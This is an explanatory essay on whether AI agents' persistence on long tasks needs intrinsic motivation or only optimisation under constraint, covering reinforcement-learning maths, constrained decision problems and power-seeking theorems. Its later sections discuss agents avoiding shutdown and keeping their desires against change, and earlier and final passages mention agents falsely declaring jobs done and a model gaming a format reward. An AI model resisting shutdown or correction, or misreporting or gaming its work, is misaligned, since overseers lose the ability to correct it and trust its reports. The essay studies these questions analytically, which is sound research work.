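# Optimisation Under Constraint, Persistent Behaviour in AI Systems, and Intrinsic Motivation

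## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Persistent behaviour in an artificial system is behaviour that keeps tending toward the same outcome over many steps and returns to it after disturbances. A thermostat shows a minimal form of it. AI systems built on language models now show a much richer form when they work for hours or days on one piece of software, fixing errors and carrying on. People disagree about what such behaviour requires. One view is that optimisation under constraints is enough, because training that rewards finishing long tasks will produce systems that stick to them. Another is that a system that keeps to its task through every setback must have something like motivation of its own.

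Choi (2026) describes a typical run in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*. Choi gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an empty code repository and asked it to build a design tool. Codex ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. After each milestone it ran tests and other automatic checks, and fixed any failures before continuing. The tool was not ready for production, but it worked well enough for Choi to test it.

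Four text files helped keep the agent on course. They held the specification and its constraints, a plan with milestones, working instructions, and a log of decisions and progress. The agent went back to them throughout the run, and Choi credits them with preventing drift. Even its habit of repairing a failure before moving on followed a rule in the plan.

OpenAI later moved more of this work into the software around the model. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a feature that lets the user state an outcome, the evidence that would prove it and the limits to respect. The software stores these, and whenever the agent finishes a turn and nothing else is pending, it can start another, until the evidence shows success, the agent is stuck, the user steps in or the budget runs out. If the user wants a response time below 120 milliseconds and the agent has brought it from 180 down to 135,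 the work continues. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) reports that the feature consists mainly of two prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. So the instruction to continue can come from outside the model each time it stops.

Reminders alone do not keep a model on task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that a capable model running inside such a loop can still lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from its goal. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. We still need to explain why some systems persist and others do not.

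### Cause, mechanism and attribution

The puzzle about the Codex run combines three questions. One is whether optimisation under constraint was enough to produce a system that behaves like this. An answer would name a training process, what it rewarded and the limits it worked within.

Another concerns the mechanism, meaning whatever carries the direction from one step to the next while the system runs. It could be a text file or a pattern of activity inside the network that represents the outcome. There may also be no single carrier, only many learned reactions that add up to steady progress.

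The last question, about attribution, is whether the mechanism counts as a desire. The answer depends on the facts about the mechanism and on what a desire is, which philosophers dispute. Much simpler systems already raise this problem. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a profile of several capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, that each come in degrees. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in some sense, as long as its limits are kept in mind, but this does not show that it wants a clean floor.

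Separating the questions shows that optimisation and motivation need not be competing explanations of persistent behaviour. Optimisation might be enough to explain it precisely because it builds motivation into what it produces. Evolution, an optimising process of a sort, produced animals with desires. The two explanations compete only if the claim is that optimisation can produce persistence without putting any motivation inside the system.

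### How training works

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a component called the critic assigns the result a number called the reward, and the training process uses the reward to adjust the policy.

The adjusting is mostly the work of gradient descent. The method calculates in which direction a small change to each weight would lower an error score, changes all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times over. (For reward the direction is simply reversed, since more is better.)

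Rewards often come late, so the training process needs a rule for weighing them. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, states the standard objective, which in expanded form is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the ways events may unfold under that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Small differences in γ matter a great deal. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the weight of a reward 100 steps away from less than a thirty-thousandth of its undiscounted value to more than a third.

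The horizon is the number of future steps that count when an action is evaluated. Chen and colleagues instead use the word to mean the number of decisions a task requires. The two numbers can differ, because a policy trained with a short horizon may still be used for a long task.

A constraint is a limit on what the optimiser may choose, such as a budget, a deadline, a rule or a bound on computation. Optimisation under constraint means finding the policy with the highest J among those the limits allow. Limits rule out options, and they can also change how an agent chooses among the rest. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose run is forcibly ended when a resource runs out, and argue that the threat of termination creates implicit trade-offs that change a rational agent's behaviour.

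A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. By itself it only produces text. A language agent is a language model in a loop with memory and tools, so that its text can run programs, edit files and trigger further steps. The software that runs this loop, called the scaffold or harness, stores the goal and the record of progress and calls the model repeatedly.

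In most deployed agents, the weights stay fixed during a run, and the agent receives no more of the reward that shaped its policy. Whatever keeps it on task twenty hours in must be in the weights, the text the model is reading, or the scaffold.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic motivation"

Motivation of one's own is usually called intrinsic motivation, and people who argue about AI use the phrase in at least three ways.

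The idea of intrinsic motivation began in psychology, as an explanation of persistence. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) traces it to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow on rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Harlow argued that an intrinsic drive was needed to explain this behaviour. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework for a parent's approval may work just as hard as one who does it out of curiosity, but only the second is intrinsically motivated.

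Even in humans, long and steady effort is poor evidence of intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci also count a student's motivation as extrinsic when she finds the work dull but values it for her career, and they report that people persist more as they make such outside aims their own. The standard behavioural test instead measures how long people spend on a task when they no longer have any outside reason to do it. The experimenter has someone do the task, with or without a reward, then announces that the work is over and leaves the person alone with the task and some distractions.

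Computer scientists borrowed the phrase, and they use "intrinsic reward" to mean a training signal that the learner computes from its own state or observations. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, music and a toy monkey. When a notable event occurred, such as the light going on, the agent received a reward proportional to 1 − P, where P was the probability its own learned model had given to that event. This was added to any ordinary task reward. Intrinsic rewards can also be based on things other than surprise. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, sorted the approaches into types, two of which are described in the survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the system can model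 its surroundings, and competence-based rewards depend on how well it can reach goals it has set itself.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard computational line separates intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. An animal's brain generates all of its reward signals, including the one for food, so they reject the idea that intrinsic rewards come from inside and extrinsic ones from outside.

In AI safety, "intrinsic motivation" tends to mean the pursuit of a terminal goal, an outcome sought for its own sake. It does not refer to novelty or enjoyment. Chai and Railton similarly distinguish end goals from the sub-goals that serve them, and observe that humans still set most of the end goals of today's agents, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. The safety concern is about a system that has acquired an end goal nobody gave it.

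The playroom agent shows how much these meanings differ. It certainly has an intrinsic reward, because the formula is in its code. If it turns on the light by accident, the event is unexpected, so the reward is high and the agent tries again. With practice it gets better at both working the switch and predicting the result, so the reward shrinks and the agent moves on to something else (the paper's word is "bored", in quotation marks). No outcome in the room holds it for long, so it has no terminal goal of the kind that would explain 25 hours on one job. Even if its terminal goal were surprise itself, that would be a goal of leaving every particular task once mastered. An agent alone with these toys would play with them and so might pass the psychologists' free-choice test, but nothing in its value estimates and update rules gives a reason to suppose that it feels satisfaction or enjoys anything.

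The Codex agent is nearly the opposite case. It pursued one outcome for a day, and Choi describes no bonus for novelty or learning in its loop. Anyone who argues that persistence needs "intrinsic motivation" therefore has to specify which of the three meanings they intend, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### What is doing the optimising

"The system optimises" is ambiguous too. At least four different things might be meant.

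Designers optimise when they try out rewards, training tasks and scaffolds and keep what works. Singh and colleagues formalise this as an outer search over possible reward functions. The search lets an agent learn with each reward function and keeps the one whose agents score best on a separate measure of fitness. The agent learns to increase its reward, while only the outer search optimises for fitness. The search can select a reward for exploring even though the fitness measure doesn't include exploration.

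The training process optimises when gradient descent moves the weights toward higher reward. We can infer from this that the finished policy behaves in ways that earned reward during training, but not how it produces that behaviour.

The trained policy may itself be an optimiser, searching among options according to an objective represented inside it. Safety researchers call such a policy a mesa-optimiser. Alternatively, it may have learned many responses that did well in training and do no search at all. Both kinds of policy could produce the same training record.

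Finally, the policy and its scaffold can optimise together, even if neither would do so alone. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be the limit of the text it could hold. The scaffold corrected this by clearing the model's working text and starting a fresh agent with a written handover. In a later model, Opus 4.5, the tendency had largely gone, so the engineer dropped the resets. Staying with the job had depended first on the scaffold and then on the weights, and someone who watched only the finished applications might not have noticed the change. This is an account of product engineering, not a controlled experiment, but measurements also support the point. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, wrapped three existing pairs of model and scaffold in a further loop of planning,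 coding and testing. After three rounds, scores were on average 52% higher than for the same pairs without the loop. Chen and colleagues count the general question of how to divide the credit between model and scaffold among the field's most consequential open measurement problems.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that persistence *needs* motivation covers every persistent system, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a system optimised under constraints that returns to its outcome after disturbances, is simple enough to inspect completely, and contains nothing that anyone would call a motive. A weaker claim is that systems good at long and messy tasks will in practice turn out to have goals of their own. A toy counterexample does little to settle this claim, because it depends on what training tends to produce in large models.

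Evidence in favour would have to come from intervention, because many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. If researchers removed a state inside the network that represents the outcome, and the agent lost direction over long stretches but remained as skilled at each step, that would be good evidence that the state carries the direction, at least in that model. Researchers could also adapt the free-choice test by deleting the goal file, switching off the automatic restarts and offering the agent other things to do, then checking whether it goes back to the old job. If it did, the direction would come from something other than the scaffold's reminders, though the test would not show satisfaction, since a trained habit could have the same effect.

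Another useful test would be to change the text of the goal halfway through a run. An agent that switched to the new goal at once would not have held the old one as a terminal goal. It would still have a disposition to follow the instructions in the file, and it would take further experiments to tell whether that disposition is itself a terminal goal or a means to some other end, such as a grader's approval.

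Some definitions of wanting leave nothing to test beyond behaviour. Nate Soares's essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* treats success at long tasks as more or less the same thing as wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning reliably bringing about an outcome despite varied obstacles. By that definition, the Codex agent wanted to finish the design tool to the extent that it could be relied on to finish it, and nothing discovered about its weights or files could show otherwise.

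## Mathematics and simulation: how horizons and constraints fix a direction

We can test the claim that persistence needs motivation with a decision problem small enough for anyone to solve exactly and read the whole solution. An agent starts in one cell of a corridor, with a reward of 1 one step to the left and a reward of 10 five steps to the right. It moves one cell at a time, and the run ends when it collects either reward.

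The discounted objective J determines which way the agent should go. Going left is worth 1, because a reward on the first step is not discounted. Going right is worth 10γ⁴, because the larger reward comes on the fifth step and is discounted four times. Going right is therefore better when 10γ⁴ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.562. With the same corridor and rewards, the optimal policy goes right at γ = 0.9, where going right is worth 6.56, and left at γ = 0.5, where going right is worth only 0.625.

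The discount factor has another standard reading, which *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) builds on. Discounting is equivalent to a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.5, the agent has one chance in sixteen of getting through four steps, and that chance of winning 10 is worth less than a certain 1. With γ = 0.9, the chance is about 66%, so the long walk is worth more. The apparent patience of the policy that goes right may therefore only be the best response to a run that will probably last.

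### A budget and a setback

Now give the agent a limited number of moves. The best move then depends on the moves left as well as the cell, and the usual way to find it is backward induction, which starts from the end. With one move left, the agent can only reach a reward in the next cell. With two moves left, a move is worth either the reward it collects or γ times the value already found for the next cell with one move left. The same step, repeated for three moves, four moves and so on, gives

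V(x, n) = max [ r + γV(x′, n − 1) ]

Here x is the agent's current cell, n is the number of moves left, r is the reward for a move, and x′ is the cell the move leads to. The maximum is over the two possible moves, and V is zero once the agent has run out of moves or collected a reward. At γ = 0.9 the best moves are as follows, with a dash where neither reward is within reach.

| Moves left | Start | 1 cell right | 2 cells right | 3 cells right | 4 cells right |
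|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | – | – | – | right |
| 2 | left | left | – | right | right |
| 3 | left | left | right | right | right |
| 4 | left | right | right | right | right |
| 5 or more | right | right | right | right | right |

Suppose a gust of wind, which the calculation did not include, blows the agent back to the start just after its first step to the right. If it began with 7 moves, it has 6 left. The table still gives "right" for the start with 6 moves, so the agent sets out again. After a second such gust, it would have 5 moves left and would go right again. After a third, it would have 4, too few to reach the 10, so it would turn left for the 1. An agent that began with 5 moves would turn left after the first gust.

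An agent using the table recovers from the gust because the table has an entry for every situation, including those off the planned route. The same calculation could have produced a fixed list of moves, "right" five times. After the gust, the four remaining moves on that list would take the agent to the cell next to the reward, where it would stop. Both the table and the list are products of optimisation, and they do equally well without the gust, but only the table makes the next move depend on where the agent is now.

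The horizon also affects whether the agent resumes its course after a disturbance. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 and plenty of moves is one cell to the right of the start. Going on to the 10 is worth 10γ³ = 1.25 and going back for the 1 is worth 0.5, so even this short-sighted agent heads right. If the wind blows it back to the start, it takes the 1, whereas an agent with γ = 0.9 would head for the 10 again.

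For a budget of 7 moves, the policy is a table of 35 entries. Once the table has been calculated, its designer can delete the rewards, the discount factor and the values, and keep only the words "left" and "right", without changing the behaviour. No entry represents the reward of 10 or a wish to get it, and if the 10 moved to the other end of the corridor, the table would still send the agent right. This is a counterexample to the strong claim. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so saying that the agent wants the 10 in the behaviourist sense adds no motive to the table.

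We can conclude much less about large systems from this example. Each additional yes-or-no fact relevant to the choice doubles the size of the table, so twenty such facts would expand it from 35 entries to more than 36 million. A software project involves far more than twenty. A neural network working on one has to apply what it learned in some situations to new ones, and representing the outcome internally could be an efficient way to do so. Experiments on the internals of networks are needed to determine whether they do this.

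### What a constraint costs

The budget of moves is a hard limit on each run. Engineers often limit an average instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, as Milosevic and colleagues set out the standard form, every step has a cost as well as a reward. If J_R is the expected discounted sum of rewards and J_C the expected discounted sum of costs, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

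where d is the permitted cost. (A Markov decision process is a set of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some chance involved.)

The usual method replaces the limit with a price. It forms the Lagrangian

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant that no policy can change. Maximising L therefore means maximising J_R − λJ_C, and this is an ordinary problem without a limit, in which the reward at each step is r − λc instead of r. The policy behaves as if it disliked the cost, with a strength of λ.

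In a version of the corridor with no budget of moves and γ = 0.9, there is a patch of wet floor on the third step to the right, with a cost of 1. The discounted cost of going right is 0.9² = 0.81. Subtracting λ times this cost makes going right worth 6.56 − 0.81λ, while going left is still worth 1. The two are equal when λ is about 6.87.

Suppose the permitted cost is 0.405, half the cost of walking right. Always going right exceeds this limit, and always going left earns less reward than the limit allows. The best permitted policy chooses at random, going right half of the time, and earns an average reward of 3.78. A solver can find the multiplier λ by raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays below. Starting from λ = 0, the policy goes right and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 6.87, the policy goes left and incurs no cost, so λ falls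 again. It settles around 6.87, which is also the rate at which expected reward increases as the limit is loosened, so raising the permitted cost by 0.01 adds about 0.069 to the expected reward.

A designer could make an agent always avoid the wet floor by setting the permitted cost to zero, or by writing a penalty of 7 for wet floor into the reward. The finished policies would be identical, and someone watching either agent might conclude that it dislikes getting wet. If the permitted cost were 1 instead, λ would be zero and the agent would no longer appear to dislike getting wet, even though the floor had not changed. In this example, λ measures how tightly the cost limit constrains the agent. The solver uses λ to find the policy, but the finished policy need not contain it.

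A limit on the average also behaves differently from a limit on each run. Under the mixed policy, half of the runs incur the full 0.81 and the others nothing. To enforce an exact limit on every run, the policy must take into account how much of the limit has already been used. Milosevic and colleagues show that a rule based only on the present state and action cannot do this unless the state includes that running total. For the same reason, the corridor table needed a separate row for each number of moves left.

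Their own constraint is closer to what people call a drive. In their method, a violation lowers the probability α that the run continues, rather than using up a budget. A reward r then counts only as αr, and the discount factor falls from γ to γα. The constraint requires the run to survive to its random end with at least a chosen probability. They prove that, for a fixed multiplier η, imposing this constraint is the same as adding η to the reward at every step. In an ordinary problem with endless runs, this bonus would not change which policy is best, because every policy collects it. Here the agent collects it only while the run survives, so it gives the agent an incentive to stay alive.

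They used the method to train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. The reward was 1 minus the effort at each step, and the constant 1 already worked as a survival incentive, so they did not need to search for a multiplier. A violation here meant breaking a limit on speed, joint torque, muscle use or the force of the feet on the ground. At its best, the gait was as realistic as one produced by an established method for natural walking. The training signal contains only a reward that counts for less, at that step and afterwards, whenever the body breaks a limit, although it is easy to describe a body trained this way as looking after itself. This reduction in reward makes precise the argument of Jarne Ornia and colleagues that the threat of termination changes what a rational agent does.

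### Constraints without an optimiser

Constraint and optimisation have worked together so far, but constraint alone can also produce persistent behaviour. If the agent tosses a coin at every step instead of following the corridor policy, and has no limit on moves, it reaches the 10 before the 1 only one time in six. If all movement to the left is then blocked, so that a toss for "left" leaves the agent where it is, it reaches the 10 every time and sets out again after every gust. The agent optimises nothing, so the one-way corridor alone determines its direction, and whoever built the corridor chose that direction.

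Gary Becker's *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) shows that budgets can make demand curves slope downwards even when consumers choose at random. Suppose consumers each have 12 to spend and pick a quantity of apples at random from what they can afford. At a price of 1, they can buy anything from 0 to 12 apples, and on average they buy 6. At a price of 2, they can buy at most 6, and the average falls to 3. Demand falls because consumers can no longer afford the larger quantities, even though none of them compares the options.

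In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a double auction with programs that made random bids and offers. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer has a private value for the good and each seller a private cost, and the market's efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. In one version, the programs could call any price in the range. In the other, no buyer could bid above its value and no seller could ask less than its cost. This rule alone brought efficiency close to 100 percent, while the programs without it did not reach efficient outcomes.

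A market with four traders shows how the rule works. Two buyers value the good at 10 and 4, and two sellers have costs of 2 and 8. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, which gains 8. Without the rule, everyone eventually trades, the total gain is 14 − 10 = 4, and efficiency is 50 percent. With the rule, the buyer at 4 can never trade with the seller at 8. The rule also caps each buyer's random bid at the value they place on the good, so one bids between 0 and 10, the other bids between 0 and 4, and the first bids higher four times in five. This makes bad pairings less likely, though still possible.

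Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning". Their claim that prices move towards the competitive price, at which supply equals demand, has held up less well. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in the late 1990s that this depends on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. Suppose that every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50, but random sellers ask anything from 50 upwards, so the average price has to be higher. When the supply and demand curves mirror each other, the errors on the two sides roughly cancel, and the average happens to be near the competitive price.

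Individual prices are also unsteady. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, simulated 150 trading periods with the rule in place and found that the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, against 1.70 in sessions with human traders. With programs that form simple beliefs from past bids and trades, it was 1.74. A little learning was enough to steady prices, which the rule alone did not do.

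Gjerstad and Shachat have another objection, which bears more directly on motivation. Gode and Sunder treat the rule as a budget that the market imposes. But a budget stops buyers from spending more money than they have, whereas this rule stops them from paying more than the good is worth to them. No market organiser could enforce the rule, because none knows what the good is worth to each buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule instead describes the traders, who accept only trades that leave them no worse off. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly finds that the random traders improve their utility without maximising it.

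This is a good objection to the claim that trader behaviour does not matter. It is weaker support for the claim that the traders have motives, because each program's supposed preference is only an upper or lower limit on a random number. *Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) makes a more modest claim than the 1993 paper, namely that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to it.

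Even where the market result holds, it does not show that individual traders persist. A trader whose bid fails bids again only because the simulation asks for another random number. Nothing carries over from one attempt to the next, so the tenth bid is no more likely to succeed than the first. The order appears only in the market as a whole, which can reach nearly all the possible gains day after day, even though no trader in it could reliably finish a job that took five steps in the right sequence.

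### Why most goals favour staying in play

A group of theorems suggests that even shutdown avoidance, the persistent behaviour that looks most personal, may not need a drive of its own.

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. One leads to a single outcome, and the other lets it choose between two other outcomes. If the three outcomes are ranked at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that pursues the best outcome will take the larger branch two times in three, even though it doesn't value having more options for its own sake.

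Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Going right is best in four of them, and death has the highest utility in the other two.

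*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) had proved a general version of this for optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes. The paper gives "most" an exact and unusual meaning, based on all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, an action tends to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many of these shuffles as the other action. The paper proves that this holds when the options beyond one action include a copy of the options beyond the other, meaning that the smaller set fits inside the larger once its states are relabelled, and when the agent cannot reach either set by another route.

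They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

In this formula, V* is the value of the best policy from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3.

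Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that cares about its average reward over an endless run will tend to avoid that state, because most shuffles of the rewards make some other long-run outcome better. The horizon matters here, as it did in the corridor. With γ = 0, an agent looks only at the next state, and Turner and colleagues point out that when every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, the number of options beyond that next state makes no difference.

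The agents in these theorems have goals, since each optimises a reward function, but they don't need a separate goal of survival to avoid shutdown. An observer who saw many of them avoid it might suppose that they all feared it, even though their rewards had nothing in common except that avoiding shutdown helped to maximise them.

Turner and Tadepalli found that the argument requires retargetability rather than optimal choice. A decision is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Precisely, this means that some fixed shuffle turns every setting that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. If n different shuffles do this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller. The settings can be rewards, but don't have to be. In one of their examples,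 the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Pac-Man avoids death in five settings out of six, although the rule doesn't evaluate anything. If a rule picks one of the three outcomes at random, Pac-Man also survives two times in three. The theorem does not cover a rule that always chooses the ghost, because no setting can redirect it.

For learning systems, Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects objects. In their example, there is a key in the first room and a sword further on, and the learning algorithm can explore a few rooms. If the key is worth more, the trained agent may stay where it is. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave to get the sword. An older algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it never gets out of the first room, so no choice of these rewards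 will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that agents trained with them will more often seek power. They say their results do not prove that anyone will build such agents.

### Training does not draw goals at random

Counting outcomes over shuffled rewards predicts a trained agent's behaviour only if training resembles shuffling. But developers choose rewards for a purpose, and training adjusts the agent over many examples of the intended task. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

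In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some random thing, but sets the concern aside to see what follows if desires are random. In a comment on the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that the assumption of random desires was meant to be charitable to the theory and is the natural place to object.

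Even on those generous terms, Gallow's result is mixed. The model randomly assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be the rational one, but a sequence of choices produces a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered a new prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If the prizes are ranked at random, the first day's prize has only a one in five chance of being the best, so the agent will usually wait.

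There is also a bias towards keeping one's present desires, which matters more for persistence. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them so that it will certainly choose a. Keeping them gives it the better of two possible outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time. An agent could therefore keep an aim because doing so serves that aim, even if it doesn't value constancy in general.

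Gallow finds no such bias towards survival or acquiring resources. In one example, an agent can take a safe choice, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives roulette, it faces the same choice again. Only roulette leads to further decisions, so more of the possible plans begin with it, and an agent with random desires is more likely to play. The theorem about shutdown gives the opposite result because there the branch with more options is also the one in which the agent stays on.

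Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection about training most fully. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values among the states would make it do otherwise, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffles would matter if slightly different training could easily have produced them. Thorstad argues that this is implausible for a system that is reasonably good at learning values, much as someone who helps an old woman across the street could not easily have been someone who enjoyed robbing her. Adding more ways to harm her would increase the number of shuffles in which harm has the highest value, but it would not make the helper more dangerous.

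Thorstad also uses the theorem's own implications to challenge it, by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can only move about and count sheep. Once Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there for good. If we accept this, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If we instead say that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would choose.

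The small count has the same weakness. If we divide Pac-Man's death into ten outcomes according to which tile he dies on, and rank all twelve outcomes at random, a death ranks first five times in six, even though the game hasn't changed. A count of outcomes predicts behaviour only if the agent's values vary from one listed outcome to the next, which depends on the agent.

Thorstad's evidence about trained systems is thin. It includes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, which it refused to do. A model's answer about what it would do is weak evidence of what it does over a long run. But the objection to counting does not depend on that exchange, and I think it succeeds against any forecast based only on the count.

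A narrower argument still holds, and it does not depend on goals being random. An agent whose task takes 25 hours cannot finish if someone stops it after three hours. Staying on is therefore useful for that task, whatever other goals the agent might have had. Whether the agent acts on this depends on how strongly it aims to finish and whether training has also taught it to stop when told.

The theorems leave that question open, because they show which choices follow from a given reward function or some other setting. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite a later argument of Turner's to caution that reward changes a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since come to see optimal policies as a misleading picture of real systems. If that is right, we could know the reward exactly and still not know what a trained agent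 is aiming at.

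## Theory of training: what reward selects

Reward reaches a network only through the training update, and a policy with two options is enough to show how the update works. Suppose the policy chooses between A and B, and its only weights are two numbers, a and b. The usual rule for turning weights into probabilities, called softmax, makes the probability of choosing A

P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both weights start at 0, so P(A) is 0.5. Choosing A earns a reward of 1 and choosing B earns 0.

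*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) takes REINFORCE, a method from 1992, as its basic example of how developers train language models on reward. After each choice, REINFORCE adds to every weight

learning rate × reward × slope

where the slope is how fast the logarithm of the chosen option's probability rises with that weight. Say the policy happens to choose A. The slope for a is 1 − P(A), or 0.5, and the slope for b is −P(B), or −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, a becomes 0.5 and b becomes −0.5, and the probability of A is now 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A second choice of A raises it to about 0.82. If the policy had chosen B at the start, the reward of 0 would have cancelled the step, and both weights would have stayed at 0.

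The reward changed the weights by scaling the step, but it was never an input to the policy, which has no inputs in this example. If training stops now and someone swaps the two rewards, the policy will still choose A 82% of the time.

Because reward works as a multiplier, it can behave quite unlike a ranking of outcomes. If 10 is added to both rewards, A earns 11 and B earns 10. A is still better by 1, and a perfect optimiser would still choose it. But if the policy tries B first, it takes a step towards B ten times as large as the one above, and the probability of A falls to about 1 in 22,000. The policy will then keep choosing B, the worse option, and each choice will make B even more likely.

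Most methods reduce this problem by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, before scaling the step. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) points out that this does not bias the update if the baseline depends only on the state. In the original example, a baseline of 0.5 turns the rewards into +0.5 and −0.5. Choosing A then strengthens A, choosing B weakens B, and either choice raises the probability of A to about 0.62.

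### Updates over a long task

When a task has many steps, the update scales each action by the rewards that follow it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives the basic form, in which the multiplier is the same discounted sum as in J, but for a single run and counted from that action onwards. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a run straight to the reward of 10 gives the first move a multiplier of 6.56 and the last a multiplier of 10. If the agent instead steps right, steps back, and then walks right five times, the step back gets a multiplier of 5.9, so this run strengthens it even though it only caused a delay. Over many runs, training comes to favour going straight on from that cell, because doing so earns more.

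Language models often receive one reward for a complete response. Without discounting, every word in a successful response then gets the same weight in the update, whether it belongs to a wrong turn, the discovery of the mistake or the repair. This suggests how training could produce persistence. If something goes wrong in many runs and only finished work earns reward, the rewarded runs will include many recoveries, and the updates will strengthen whatever produced them, whether that was a fixed reaction to error messages or a plan for finishing the job.

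Training can only strengthen what the policy already does at least occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, describes a model that cannot yet solve its mathematics problems but can put a number in a box, as the answer format requires. Its format score rises to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero. The training update reinforces boxed answers because they occur and earn some reward, while correct answers hardly ever occur. This explains the result without the handbook's claim that the model chases whatever reward is within reach.

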